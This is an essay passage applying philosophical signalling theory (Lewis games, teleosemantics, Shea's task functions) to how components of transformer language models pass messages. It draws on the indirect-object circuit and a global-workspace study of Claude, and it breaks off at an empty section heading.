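A stream of 768 numbers has room for 768 directions at right angles to one another, so counting messages would be simple if each had its own such direction. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent far more features than that by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which they call superposition. Superposition can work because only a few features are active at any one time.

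Suppose a stream of two numbers carries three messages, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When a component sends only the first message, at strength 1, that message's reader gets 1 and the other two readers get −0.5. If the readers treat negative numbers as 0, as a rectifier does, the message affects only its own reader. When two components send the first two messages together, the stream holds (0.5, 0.87), and their readers each get about 0.5 instead of 1.

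In Lewis's game, the receiver's input depends only on what the sender did, but under superposition it also depends on what other components write. This is a reason not to call every component that responds to an activation a receiver. A reader may respond slightly to a message only because the direction it reads overlaps with the message's direction. The overlap usually interferes with the reader's computation, so it doesn't help explain why the sender's rule persists. In the terms of Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, the message therefore has no functional content for that reader.

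### Games with several receivers

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in the brain. According to Artiga, a neuron can receive from one to about 100,000 inputs, and a typical sender is connected to many receivers. He considers this a problem for theories that derive content from one sender and one receiver, and looks to game theory for a solution.

Artiga relies on a model from Skyrms, who treats games with several senders, several receivers or both as building blocks of signalling networks. The model has four states and two senders. One sender can tell whether the state is in {S1, S2} or {S3, S4}, and the other can tell whether it is in {S1, S3} or {S2, S4}. Each sends one of two signals. The receiver has four acts, one of them right in each state, and everyone gets 1 when the receiver chooses the right act. The two signals together can identify the state, but neither can alone.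 The perfect signalling systems are the only strict equilibria, meaning that anyone who alone changes their rule does worse. Artiga compares this to how the brain locates a sound by combining signals from both ears.

Skyrms's receiver gets the two signals separately, whereas a component reading a transformer's residual stream gets their sum. Suppose both senders write +1 or −1 along the same direction. The sums for the four states are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the receiver can't tell S2 from S3. If the first sender writes +2 or −2 instead, the sums are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the receiver can tell all four states apart. It could also do so if the senders wrote along two directions at right angles.

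Artiga concludes from this model that the theory can handle multiple senders and receivers, but the model has only one receiver. It therefore fits a neuron that collects many inputs better than a neuron or attention head whose output goes to many components.

Economists have studied a sender with more than one receiver. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled a sender who knows which of two states obtains and makes a claim about it to two receivers. The claim costs nothing and nobody can check it. Each receiver then chooses an act, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two acts. Write q₁ and q₂ for what the sender gains when the first receiver believes the truth in states 1 and 2, and r₁ and r₂ for the same gains with the second receiver. A lie that a receiver believes earns 0. The sender can be credible

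- to the first receiver in private if q₁ and q₂ are both at least 0;
- to the second receiver in private if r₁ and r₂ are both at least 0;
- to both in public if q₁ + r₁ and q₂ + r₂ are both at least 0.

One of their examples is a firm that wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. In private it would always tell the rating agency that profits are high and the union that they are low, so neither would believe it. Suppose that honesty with the agency gains the firm 3 when profits are high and loses it 1 when they are low, while honesty with the union loses it 1 when profits are high and gains it 3 when they are low. Honesty with both then gains the firm 2 in either case, so its public statements can be credible although its private ones can't. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. A second audience can also destroy credibility, as when somebody writes a less honest letter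 of recommendation because its subject will read it.

### What a shared loss changes

When all the parties share one payoff, the sender gains whenever a receiver gains, so every q and r is positive. In this case, which Farrell and Gibbons call full communication, the sender is credible to either receiver in private and to both in public. The residual stream is a public channel, but components trained on a single loss share one payoff, so the presence of one audience doesn't affect the sender's honesty towards another.

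The readers still have to coordinate. Farrell and Gibbons assume that each receiver's payoff depends on the state and on her own act but not on the other receiver's act. Components of a network regularly violate this assumption. If one head has already raised the score of "Mary" enough, a second head that raises it further may increase the loss by making the network overconfident.

Readers can also disagree about the code. Give the two-weight network from the discussion of gradient descent a second receiver, so that the sender's weight is w and the receivers' weights are v₁ and v₂:

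loss = (1 − v₁w)²/2 + (1 − v₂w)²/2

dw/dt = v₁(1 − v₁w) + v₂(1 − v₂w).

Each receiver contributes one term to the sender's rate of change. If the sender's weight w starts at 0.5, v₁ at 1 and v₂ at −1, the first receiver's term is 0.5 and the second's is −1.5. The two receivers share every payoff, but their terms push w in opposite directions. The weight falls to about 0.25 while the second receiver adjusts, then rises, and training ends with w near 0.89 and v₁ and v₂ both near 1.13.

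After that, the code is harder to change than it was with one receiver, because the penalty for reversing only the sender's weight would now be 2 for each receiver, or 4 in total. A message with many readers should therefore be more firmly fixed than a message with one, just as a traffic signal is harder to change than a code between two friends.

### Three ways to name the receiver

We can define the receiver as one component that reads the activation, a group of such components, or everything downstream of the sender, and each choice gives the message different content.

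Treating each link from the sender to one reader separately makes content relative to that reader. Path patching encourages this choice because it tests one link at a time. Suppose a head produces a different signal in each of three states. Reader X does one thing in S1 and another in S2 and S3, while reader Y does one thing in S3 and another in S1 and S2. The signals then mean different things to the two readers:

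| Signal | For reader X | For reader Y | For X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | S1 | S1 or S2 | S1 |
| M2 | S2 or S3 | S1 or S2 | S2 |
| M3 | S2 or S3 | S3 | S3 |

Treating X and Y as one receiver pools their contents. M2 then means that S2 obtains, which is more specific than what it means to X or Y alone. Pooling is natural when several components use a message in much the same way. Merullo and colleagues studied the S-inhibition channel using only one of the three name movers and report that the choice of mover made little difference, so the three can count as one receiver without much loss. Pooling is less natural when the readers are unrelated, because there may be no component that uses the specific content attributed to the group.

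If everything downstream is treated as the receiver, the question is what the message does to the network's final output. This gives a single answer for each message, but the answer may depend heavily on the text, and averaging over many texts can hide a consistent use. For example, the position signal in the indirect-object circuit makes the name mover avoid the first name or the second, whatever the names are. The signal lowers the score of "John" in some sentences and raises it in others, so its average effect on any particular name will be small, even though the name mover uses it in the same way every time.

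In *What kind of information is brain information?*, Rathkopf describes a similar argument, which he takes from Cao, that the firing of a single neuron has no meaning. An organism's behaviour usually comes from a great many neurons, each of which contributes only a little, so no neuron's firing gets a particular meaning from the behaviour it leads to. Rathkopf thinks the division between meaningful large-scale activity and meaningless small-scale activity is too simple. The argument also depends on treating the organism's behaviour as the relevant response. If the receiver is instead the next group of neurons, a single neuron's contribution need not be so small.

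The training process gives some guidance on the choice of receiver. In the two-receiver network, the sender's weight changes by the sum of two terms, one for each receiver. If a reader's term stayed at zero throughout training, that reader had no part in shaping the message, so the message is only a cue for it. To say what a signal means, we could then treat as the receiver those readers whose terms did most to shape the sender's rule and keep it in place. In a large network, probably nobody has recorded these terms, and they would change during training, but this approach at least makes the choice of receiver depend on facts about the network rather than on the observer's convenience.

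### Informing one reader and commanding another

A smoke detector might be wired to a sprinkler and to a guard's desk. The sprinkler turns on whenever the detector goes off, but a guard who knows that someone is cooking in room 4 may do nothing. The same signal works as a command to the sprinkler and as a report to the guard.

The network that writes software could contain something similar. Suppose two components read its pattern for failing tests. One is a head that raises the scores of tokens that begin an edit to the program whenever the pattern is present. The other is an MLP block that combines the pattern with a record of what the user asked for. If the user wanted the program fixed, the block helps the network look for the error, and if the user wanted a summary of the test results, it helps the network report that the tests failed. Lewis suggested that a signal is indicative when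 the receiver has discretion. On that view, the pattern is an indicative signal to the MLP block, meaning that the tests are failing, and an imperative signal to the head, meaning that it should start an edit.

Millikan's pushmi-pullyu signals both describe and direct for a single reader, whereas here each reader gets only one kind of content. Whether the pattern belongs to the network's model of its world or to its aims might therefore depend on the reader. Rathkopf says that perceptual representations in the brain function like reports and motor representations like instructions. An activation in the middle of a network may function as a report for some components and as an instruction for others.

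### Counting the readers that respond

The layer-5 head's output could have at most 80 readers. To find how many use it, a researcher could apply path patching to each potential reader in turn, which would exclude heads that respond only because an earlier head did.

The result would still depend on a threshold, because superposition would probably make a large share of the 80 respond a little. Franco and colleagues faced a similar problem when tracing signals in GPT-2 small, and they kept only the pieces whose removal lowered a head's attention below a chosen level.

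Removing readers is a worse way to count them. That test would miss the three name movers, the most important readers of the S-inhibition message, because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. The backup heads also make the count uncertain because their response depends on whether the name movers are working. We can say that the message has one set of active readers in the intact network and another in the damaged one. If we treat the name movers and their backups as a single receiver, the message has the same content in both networks.

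### Broadcasting in a large model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that a great many components read. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory, according to which information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many specialised processes can use. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

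Their method, the Jacobian lens, treats everything downstream as the receiver. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the stream at one position would change the final stream at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final stream ÷ change in stream at this layer).

Combining J with the output map gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. A stream that points along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "France" now or later. There are more of these directions than numbers in the stream, so the same activation can be described with them in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore choose descriptions that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space.

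Researchers tested how widely other components read a J-space direction by giving the model prompts that asked for different facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. They replaced the direction for France with the direction for China, in exactly the same way for every question, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst, and most failures occurred where the original direction had been weak.

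These results fit a pooled receiver well. The parts of the network that find capitals and the parts that find languages respond differently to the direction, but both responses are correct only if the direction stands for the country. If it stood for the answer to one question, the same replacement would not have worked for the other questions. However, about half of the trials failed even at double strength, so the evidence is much better for countries than for concepts in general.

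Some tasks don't use the direction even when it is present. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" showed up in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. The components that continue the text evidently get the language from somewhere else in the stream. Which components read a message can therefore vary with the task, and finding the message in the stream doesn't show that any component is using it on that occasion.

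Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of broadcasting in the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of individual neurons hardly more than random ones. The J-space result is less surprising given that the lens picks out directions with a large average effect on the output, since a direction could hardly have such an effect if the layers in between barely responded to it. They also measured each direction in isolation, and they note that a block's response may depend on what else is in the stream.

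To test the role of attention heads, they switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the stream during the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Switching off these heads reduced the rate at which it named the concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads, so most routine prediction doesn't depend on this copying.

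J-space directions account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, so the lens cannot find most of what components write. What it misses may include many messages with a single reader, and messages, like the position signal, that have no word attached to them. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the workspace only approximately, partly because it covers only concepts that have a single token.

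The researchers don't claim that the model has the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. The model has no obviously separate input processors, and information moves forward through its layers without the brain's recurrent loops. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with one of the researchers, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

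In one of the paper's experiments, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also measurably improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space in those situations, and removing those directions largely undid the improvement. Training what the model would say had changed a message that other parts of the network also used to determine what it did. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting one use of a shared activation will leave its other uses unchanged.

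## Whether a component's message can be about the outside world

Revere learned about the British army from the lanterns. A name mover head, however, takes in only numbers that other components computed and sends its output to other components, so its messages might not be about anything outside the network. In 2012, Rosa Cao raised the same doubt about neurons and concluded that it was largely justified.

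### Competence and flexibility

Working within teleosemantics, Cao gave two conditions a receiver must meet for the signals it gets to mean anything. It must be competent, meaning that it can use the signals to gain rewards from its environment, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them.

Single neurons have little competence to act on the outside world. Artiga quotes Cao's remark that the world in which a neuron can act "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". A neuron's firing may correlate closely with events outside the animal, but the neuron can't do anything about them. Larger groups of neurons have the same problem, since most activity in the brain's sensory areas can affect only other brain areas, not muscles. Cao therefore held that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly meaningful, and that representing the world requires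 a receiver at the level of the whole organism.

An attention head is in much the same situation, since it gains only when the whole network does well. The flexibility condition is easier for it to meet. If flexibility means that the response should depend on more than the signal, the name mover head is flexible, because the same position signal leads it to copy "Mary" in one sentence and "Susan" in another. If it means that the receiver can change how it responds to signals, the head is flexible only during training.

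A block of layers can combine many more signals than one head, but layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small still depend on earlier layers for their input and on the output map for any effect on the prediction. The residual stream makes this isolation milder than it is in the brain. Duplicate-token head 0.1 reads the words almost directly, and the output map can read what name mover 9.9 wrote directly. The indirect-object circuit therefore runs from the words to the prediction in a few steps. That looks like the loop from outside input to outside output that Cao asks for, but the circuit needs the MLP blocks to do its task and has no reward of its own.

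The whole network does better. In pre-training, its loss is lower when it predicts the next token well. Its predictions don't affect the training text, just as a bet doesn't affect a horse race. But a bettor can still win money by acting on a tip, and in that sense the network is competent. If later training depends on whether programs the network wrote pass their tests, the network clearly acts on something outside itself.

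| Unit | Can it gain from its environment by using signals? | Can its response to a signal vary? |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | Only through the rest of the network | Yes, with the rest of the stream |
| A block of middle layers | Only through the layers around it | Yes, with the rest of the stream |
| Whole network predicting fixed text | Yes, if predicting counts as acting | Yes, with the rest of the text |
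| Whole network trained on tasks | Yes | Yes, with the rest of the text |

So if Cao's conditions are right, world-directed content belongs to the network and not to any message inside it.

### Chains of signals

Artiga replies that the conditions belong to Cao's version of teleosemantics, in which whether a state represents anything depends only on its receiver, and the receiver must be an agent. In Artiga's own version, as in Millikan's, parts of a system can be receivers. A frog's motor system can be the receiver of a signal from its visual system, even though only the whole frog catches flies.

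This removes the demand that a head be competent but not the isolation, which Artiga considers a real difficulty for his own version too. His proposed solution uses Skyrms's model of three players in a row. The sender observes one of two equally likely states, S1 or S2, and sends B or C. An intermediary sees only that signal and sends D or F. The receiver sees only the intermediary's signal and performs A1 or A2. All three get the same payoff if the act suits the state. In one successful arrangement, S1 leads to B, then D, then A1, while S2 leads to C, then F, then A2. Skyrms showed that such chains can evolve and that the successful arrangements are the only strict equilibria. Artiga compares the chain to touch, where signals from the skin pass through the brainstem and the thalamus before they reach the cortex.

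The model shows that an isolated player can acquire a function, but it doesn't yet show what the player's signal is about. Artiga leaves that question open. D could mean that S1 is the case or only that the sender sent B.

Errors help to show whether D is about the sender's signal B or the state S1. Suppose the sender gets the state wrong one time in ten, while the intermediary makes no errors. D then matches B every time but matches S1 only nine times in ten, and the players get their payoff exactly when D matches S1. Because only the match with S1 distinguishes success from failure, D's functional content, in the terms of Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, is S1, although the intermediary never observes the state.

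The same reasoning works for a deep feedforward network. Add a middle layer with weight u to the two-weight network, so that the output is vuws, where s is the state:

loss = (1 − vuw)²/2

du/dt = vw(1 − vuw).

The middle layer receives only the first layer's number, but the error used to correct its weight is 1 − vuw, which measures how far the final output is from the state. Four patterns of signs make the output correct: all three weights positive, or any two of them negative. Skyrms's chain also has four perfect arrangements, since the sender and the intermediary can each use either of two codes and the receiver must then fit both.

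Depth does cause a problem that doesn't appear with three players. With twelve weights in a row, each equal to 0.1, the error that reaches any one of them is multiplied by the other eleven, a factor of 10⁻¹¹. Training would hardly move the weights, and the messages would stay close to zero. A transformer avoids this because each layer adds its output to the stream. If each layer multiplies its input by 1 + 0.1, the factor is about 2.9, so the error at the output can still change a message many layers earlier.

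For the position signal, the state at the far end of the causal chain is the order of the names in the sentence. If the duplicate-token heads got the position wrong, the S-inhibition heads would pass the mistake on, the name movers would copy the wrong name and the loss would rise. So the position signal is about the sentence, which is outside the network, and not just about what the duplicate-token heads computed.

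Brains also send signals from later processing areas back to earlier ones. Artiga describes an experiment in which researchers cooled area V5 in macaque monkeys. This weakened, and sometimes silenced, responses in V1, an earlier visual area that sends input to V5. He models this feedback as a dialogue between two players. The first player faces one of two problems and signals which one it is. The second then observes the relevant feature of the world and reports it, and the first acts. A signalling system can evolve in this game too.

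A feedforward network has no such dialogue in a single pass. An attention head's query looks like a question and the value it retrieves looks like an answer, but the other positions' keys and values don't depend on the query, so nothing corresponds to choosing what to observe. Generating text with a language model does create a loop, because the last layer's result at one position can leave the network as a chosen token and return as input to the first layer at the next position.

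### Content from the task of the whole system

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an account that doesn't need an inner receiver with interests. He starts from how cognitive scientists use content to explain behaviour. They treat a pattern of neural activity as being about something in the environment that the animal reacts to and acts on. He confines his account mainly to unconscious, low-level processing and leaves beliefs and desires aside.

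On this account, the system as a whole must have what Shea calls a task function. This is an outcome that it reaches reliably in varied circumstances and that a process such as learning from feedback has stabilised. The philosopher Frances Egan, a critic of the account, lists two further conditions for an internal state to be a representation:

- It stands in an "exploitable relation" to features of the environment that matter for the task. The relation can be a correlation, or a correspondence of structure like that between a map and a town.
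- The system processes the state according to an algorithm, and this processing is crucial to performing the task.

On this view, a state's content is the condition whose relation to the state explains the system's success. In the indirect-object circuit, the position signal correlates with where the repeated name first occurred, and the network uses the signal to avoid that name and copy the other one. The signal represents that position because it helps the whole network succeed, whether or not the S-inhibition heads or the name movers gain anything.

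Shea's account also allows for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that Cao co-wrote, describes a looser concept common in machine learning, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so every hidden layer represents the network's input. The review points out that this concept can't identify mistakes. Somebody wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, but their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anybody else's. On Shea's account, those states misrepresent the scene because reaching succeeded in the past when states like these corresponded to objects on a particular side.

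The loose concept also assigns too many contents to a single signal. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, since its activity correlates with all three. On Shea's account, the cell represents whichever of these best explains how the animal succeeds at its task.

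But it can do so only once we know what the task is. The network that writes software has a pattern for failing tests, but suppose the test program sometimes reports a failure when the software works. If training rewarded the network for passing the tests, the pattern's match with the report explains the reward, and the pattern means that the test program reports a failure. If training rewarded it for software that people could use, the pattern may mean that the software is broken. The pattern itself could be identical in both cases. Engineers can look up what they rewarded, which biologists can't do for a frog, but they can still describe it more or less broadly, for instance as predicting a token or as completing a sentence correctly.

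The choice of task may be part of what worries Egan. In his reply to critics, Shea reports her objections that his account has an unrecognised pragmatic element and that it leaves contents with no explanatory role. "Pragmatic" here means that content depends partly on the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation, and those purposes could easily influence which task they choose.

Wang and colleagues could describe which heads affect which without saying what any signal is about. Describing the signals' content also explains why that arrangement lowers the loss, which it does because the repeated name usually isn't the one that comes next. This seems to be a real addition, though it explains the network's success over many sentences and not how it computes any particular answer.

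### Control without signalling

A system might also represent the world even if its internal messages don't. Viera, in *Representation Without Informative Signalling*, argues that the mammalian body clock does so. The clock is a small region of the hypothalamus whose overall state follows a steady 24-hour rhythm. But its outputs are fixed chemical packets that each trigger one response, such as melatonin production. When the seasons change or food arrives at a new hour, the clock releases the same packets at different times. The same packet can therefore occur at many times of day, so it gives the receiving organ no definite information about the time.

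Viera compares two ways for a parent to manage children who can't keep track of time. The parent can call out "It's 7:30!" and leave the children to work out what to do, or call "school!" at the right moment. The second parent uses knowledge of the time without passing it on. Viera concludes that representation is basically a matter of control. Signals need to be informative only when the receiver must choose between several possible acts.

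He uses chipmunks to show that the clock represents time and not something else. In one study, chipmunks with damaged clocks were active at night, and weasels killed them far more often than other chipmunks. The state of a healthy clock therefore correlates with weasel activity as well as with time. But the same clock also regulates body temperature, and all the behaviours it controls shift together when something resets it. The time of day explains the clock's success across this whole range, whereas weasel activity can't explain its success in regulating body temperature.

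The last step of the indirect-object circuit is like a parent calling "school!". The name mover uses information about which name was repeated, but it mainly contributes a higher score for "Mary" to the prediction. The output map responds to that contribution in the same way whatever the reason the head selected Mary. A researcher who examined only this last message would therefore underestimate what the network had computed. The name mover gets its information by a signal from other heads, as the parent gets the time from a watch. The body clock is different because, as Viera points out, the regions that produce its outputs are themselves part of the clock. A closer match to the body clock would be information that a large set of components holds jointly and that no single message between them carries.

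### Prediction as a route to the world

In predictive processing, a theory of the brain, every internal message serves prediction, which makes the theory a natural comparison for a language model. It holds that the brain contains a hierarchy of models, each of which predicts the activity of the model below it and passes up any error it can't account for. Only the lowest level deals with the senses directly. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, treat neighbouring models as senders and receivers and assign content to their messages as Millikan does.

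They argue that each model has the function of minimising prediction error over the long run. Following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, they hold that this amounts to gaining information about the world. If a model does better by relying on a signal than by ignoring it, explaining why requires citing a relation between the signal and some external condition.

Pain and Mann's example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its highest-level model selects the goal, and predictions of what pressing the lever feels like pass down the hierarchy. Since the rat isn't yet pressing the lever, these predictions are false, and the error disappears only when the rat moves. The messages pass between models inside the rat's head, but on this view they are about the lever. Pain and Mann use teleosemantics only for these signals. They think the models themselves may represent the world by resembling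 its causal structure.

Unlike this hierarchy, a transformer sends errors between its layers only during training, when they travel backwards. A more important difference is that the rat's predictions are tested against a lever and food, while a language model's are tested against text. Lower prediction error makes a model more accurate about the source of its input, which for a language model in pre-training is what people have written.

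### What a language model's world contains

Text and the world usually agree closely enough that a network's behaviour doesn't show which it tracks, so the cases where they differ matter most. Suppose a bridge is 310 metres long, but 95 per cent of the texts that give its length say 300 and the rest say 310. A network that assigns these figures probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20 at that point in the text. A network that reverses the probabilities, and so favours the true length, has a loss of about 2.85. Pre-training would therefore keep a message that matched the usual figure and change one that matched the true length. This favours a narrow view of a language model's world, as do Mallory's analysis of word vectors and Wu's suggestion that a network's states may be only compressed statistics.

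The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that large models converge on one underlying reality. Landau and Keren note a more modest reading, on which the models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. On that reading, an internal state could be about either the things described or the descriptions. They connect this difficulty with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light sets off the same brain state as a dog, correlation alone can't show that the state means "dog" and not "dog or horse in bad light". They recommend asking what an activation does in a particular task instead of measuring how similar models are in general.

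*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a network's internal structure and the world isn't enough to give the network's states real-world content, but could be if the network used the match in a way that explained its success at a task. The obstacle is that a system confined to text doesn't seem to have tasks of the right kind.

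The wider view gets some support from the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, in which replacing the direction for France changed several of the model's answers together. Viera's argument about the clock suggests looking for a single content that explains all these uses, and the country is a good candidate. But the way people use the word "France" across many texts would explain them too. The bridge example suggests that when this usage differs from the facts about the country, a network trained only to predict text will learn to follow the usage.

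Some kinds of later training can change this. If the people who rate the network's answers have read the same texts, they will also approve of 300 metres, so the network's success will still depend on what people believe rather than on the bridge's actual length. Running the programs that a network writes connects its success to the world more strongly, because a program that divides by zero will crash regardless of what anyone has written about it. A message that helps the network avoid such crashes can be about the program itself, even if the sending component has access only to the numbers in its own stream.

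## What the tests for indicative and imperative content need

Philosophers have proposed several tests to distinguish indicative from imperative content, but they designed them for animals, people or idealised players. Some need a party that can choose how to respond. Others need payoffs, a list of possible acts, or a record of how the code came about. A network doesn't supply all of these.

### Which side deliberates

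According to *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007), Lewis's suggestion about discretion was that a signal is indicative if the receiver must deliberate and the sender need not. It is imperative if the sender must deliberate and the receiver must not, and neutral if both descriptions fit. The snake call of vervet monkeys is plausibly indicative, because a monkey that hears it stands on its hind legs, looks around and then has to decide what to do. The leopard call is plausibly imperative, because it usually sends the monkeys straight up a tree. An attention head can't deliberate, and it has discretion only in the sense that its response depends on other activations besides the signal.

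Huttegger made deliberation part of the game. The sender may deliberate before signalling, and the receiver may deliberate before acting. In S1 the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act at once, as when a predator is close. In S2 the receiver should deliberate instead, as when the predator is far away. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and only the right party deliberates, and 0 otherwise. California ground squirrels seem to signal this way. They have one call mainly for aerial predators and another mainly for ground predators, but sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is close and the ground call for an aerial predator that is far away.

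Huttegger's game has 54 equilibria in pure strategies. Two are strict, and his simulations always ended at one of them. At both, the signal for S1 is imperative and the signal for S2 is indicative. In a second version, the players still get half the payoff if they swap roles and the receiver chooses the right act. About 80 per cent of runs then reached one of the two best equilibria, and in the rest one party always deliberated and the other never did. Huttegger notes that the distinction matters less as the payoff for swapped roles rises towards the full payoff of 1. His test therefore needs a penalty for letting the wrong party deliberate. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for computation, and an attention head does the same multiplications for every text, so there is no benefit in leaving the work to another component.

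He also allows a looser reading, on which deliberation is any mechanism that processes information and produces an output, even in a single cell. The test is then which side of the signal combines it with other information, and that can be determined for a network.

Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports another objection, from Franke (2012), that field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether a speaker has deliberated. Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* proposes the criteria linguists use to distinguish clause types. Activations have no clauses, so that proposal is of little use here. Chen also points out that the objection has less force against Huttegger's animal signals.

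### What a signal leaves open

Kevin Zollman objected that at Huttegger's best equilibria every signal carries perfect information about both the state and the act. A report should indicate the state without determining the act, and a command should do the reverse. Chen describes Zollman's 2011 game, which was meant to capture this difference. One sender signals to two receivers who must perform different acts. In state S1 the first receiver should perform act A1 and the second A2, and in state S2 they should swap.

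At one kind of equilibrium, the sender gives both receivers M1 in S1 and M2 in S2, and the receivers follow different rules for responding. M1 identifies the state, but one receiver responds with A1 and the other with A2, so on average it doesn't determine the act. Zollman counts M1 as indicative. At the other kind of equilibrium, the sender gives M1 to whichever receiver should perform A1, and M2 to the other one. M1 then determines the act but not the state, so it is imperative.

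The test needs at least two receivers that the sender can address separately and that choose from the same list of acts. A component can address two receivers separately by writing along different directions. But an attention head responds by moving attention and copying something, while an MLP block responds by adding a vector at one position, so two receivers often have no acts in common.

Neither game allows a report and a command about the same thing, such as "The door is closed" and "Close the door". Chen's own game does. The state has three parts, which I will call the fact, the context and the setting, and each has two possible values. The sender sees the fact and the setting, and the receiver sees only the context. The fact alone determines the right act under one setting, while under the other the right act depends on both the fact and the context. The message has two parts. At eight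 equilibria, one part (the body) tracks the fact and the other (the marker) tracks the setting.

Chen interprets one value of the marker as imperative, because the receiver can act without consulting the context, and the other as indicative, because the receiver must consult the context before acting. The same body can appear with either marker. Chen concedes that the marker could instead be a plain report of the setting. This test needs a list of acts and a receiver with access to information that the message lacks. Transformer components often have such access, because they can read whatever else is in the residual stream.

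### Comparing information about states and acts

Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein proposed a test in 2016 that doesn't require anyone to deliberate. As Klein summarised it on the blog Philosophy of Brains, a signal is imperative when very diverse states give rise to it but the best responses are much alike. Many different things can make the skin itch, for instance, and all they have in common is that scratching helps. A signal is indicative when the states are alike and the best responses are diverse.

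To turn this into a number, we can use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; S) = sum over all u and s of P(u, s) × log₂[P(u, s) / (P(u) × P(s))].

Here U is a unit's value and S is the state. Replacing S with the act A gives the information about acts. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose eight bodily conditions are equally likely, four of them cause an itch, and people scratch exactly when they itch. The itch carries 1 bit about the condition and 1 bit about the act, so comparing the two amounts gives a tie. But the condition has 3 bits of uncertainty and the act has only 1, so the itch removes a third of the uncertainty about the condition and all of the uncertainty about the act. The itch is therefore imperative by this fractional measure.

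Both measures need a list of states, a list of acts, and data on how often each state and act occurs with each value of the signal. They don't need payoffs or training history, so researchers can apply them to any network they can run.

### Functions

Shea and colleagues derive a signal's functional content from payoffs. They first find the baseline, which is what the players would average if the receiver used the single best act for every occasion and ignored signals. When both players have the same payoffs and the receiver responds to M with one act, each state's share of M's content is proportional to

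P(Sᵢ | M) × (payoff in Sᵢ − baseline),

or to 0 if the payoff isn't above the baseline. In one of their cases there are three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender uses M1 for both S1 and S2, and the receiver responds with A1, which pays 7 in S1 and 4 in S2. The best single act without signals would average 4. M1's informational content is therefore "S1 or S2", but its functional content is S1 alone, because the signal gains the players nothing in S2.

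This definition needs payoffs, a baseline and an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. The loss can serve as the payoff, and training roughly maintains the network's rules. The baseline would come from replacing the signal with a constant and retraining the readers, since the definition lets the receiver make its best response without the signal. When the players' payoffs differ, the definition uses the smaller gain, but components that share a loss have the same gain. The larger difficulty is that the definition covers only content about states, so without a counterpart for acts it can't classify any signal as imperative.

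The account of content in Shea's 2018 book covers both indicative and imperative content, since, as Martínez points out in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, it recognises "directive representations" alongside descriptive ones. The account derives content from what explains the system's success at its task, which suggests a way to tell the two kinds apart. A state is descriptive if the system succeeds because the state matches a condition that holds anyway, and directive if the system succeeds because the state leads it to bring a condition about. This test needs a task and a history that explains why the system is good at it, but not a choosing party, a single receiver or separate payoffs.

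| Test | What it needs | What a trained network supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Two parties that can deliberate | Components whose responses depend on other activations |
| Huttegger | Also a penalty when the wrong party deliberates | A loss, but no charge for computation |
| Zollman | Several receivers with one list of acts, whom the sender can address separately | Many readers and separate directions, but seldom one list of acts |
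| Chen | A list of acts and a receiver with its own context | Context in the stream; the analyst has to list the acts |
| Martínez and Klein | Lists of states and acts, with data on both | Data for any lists the analyst chooses |
| Shea and colleagues | Payoffs, a baseline and a maintained equilibrium | A loss, a baseline after retraining, and roughly an equilibrium |
| Shea (2018) | A task and a history of success at it | Both, if someone knows how training went |

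### A light and a switch

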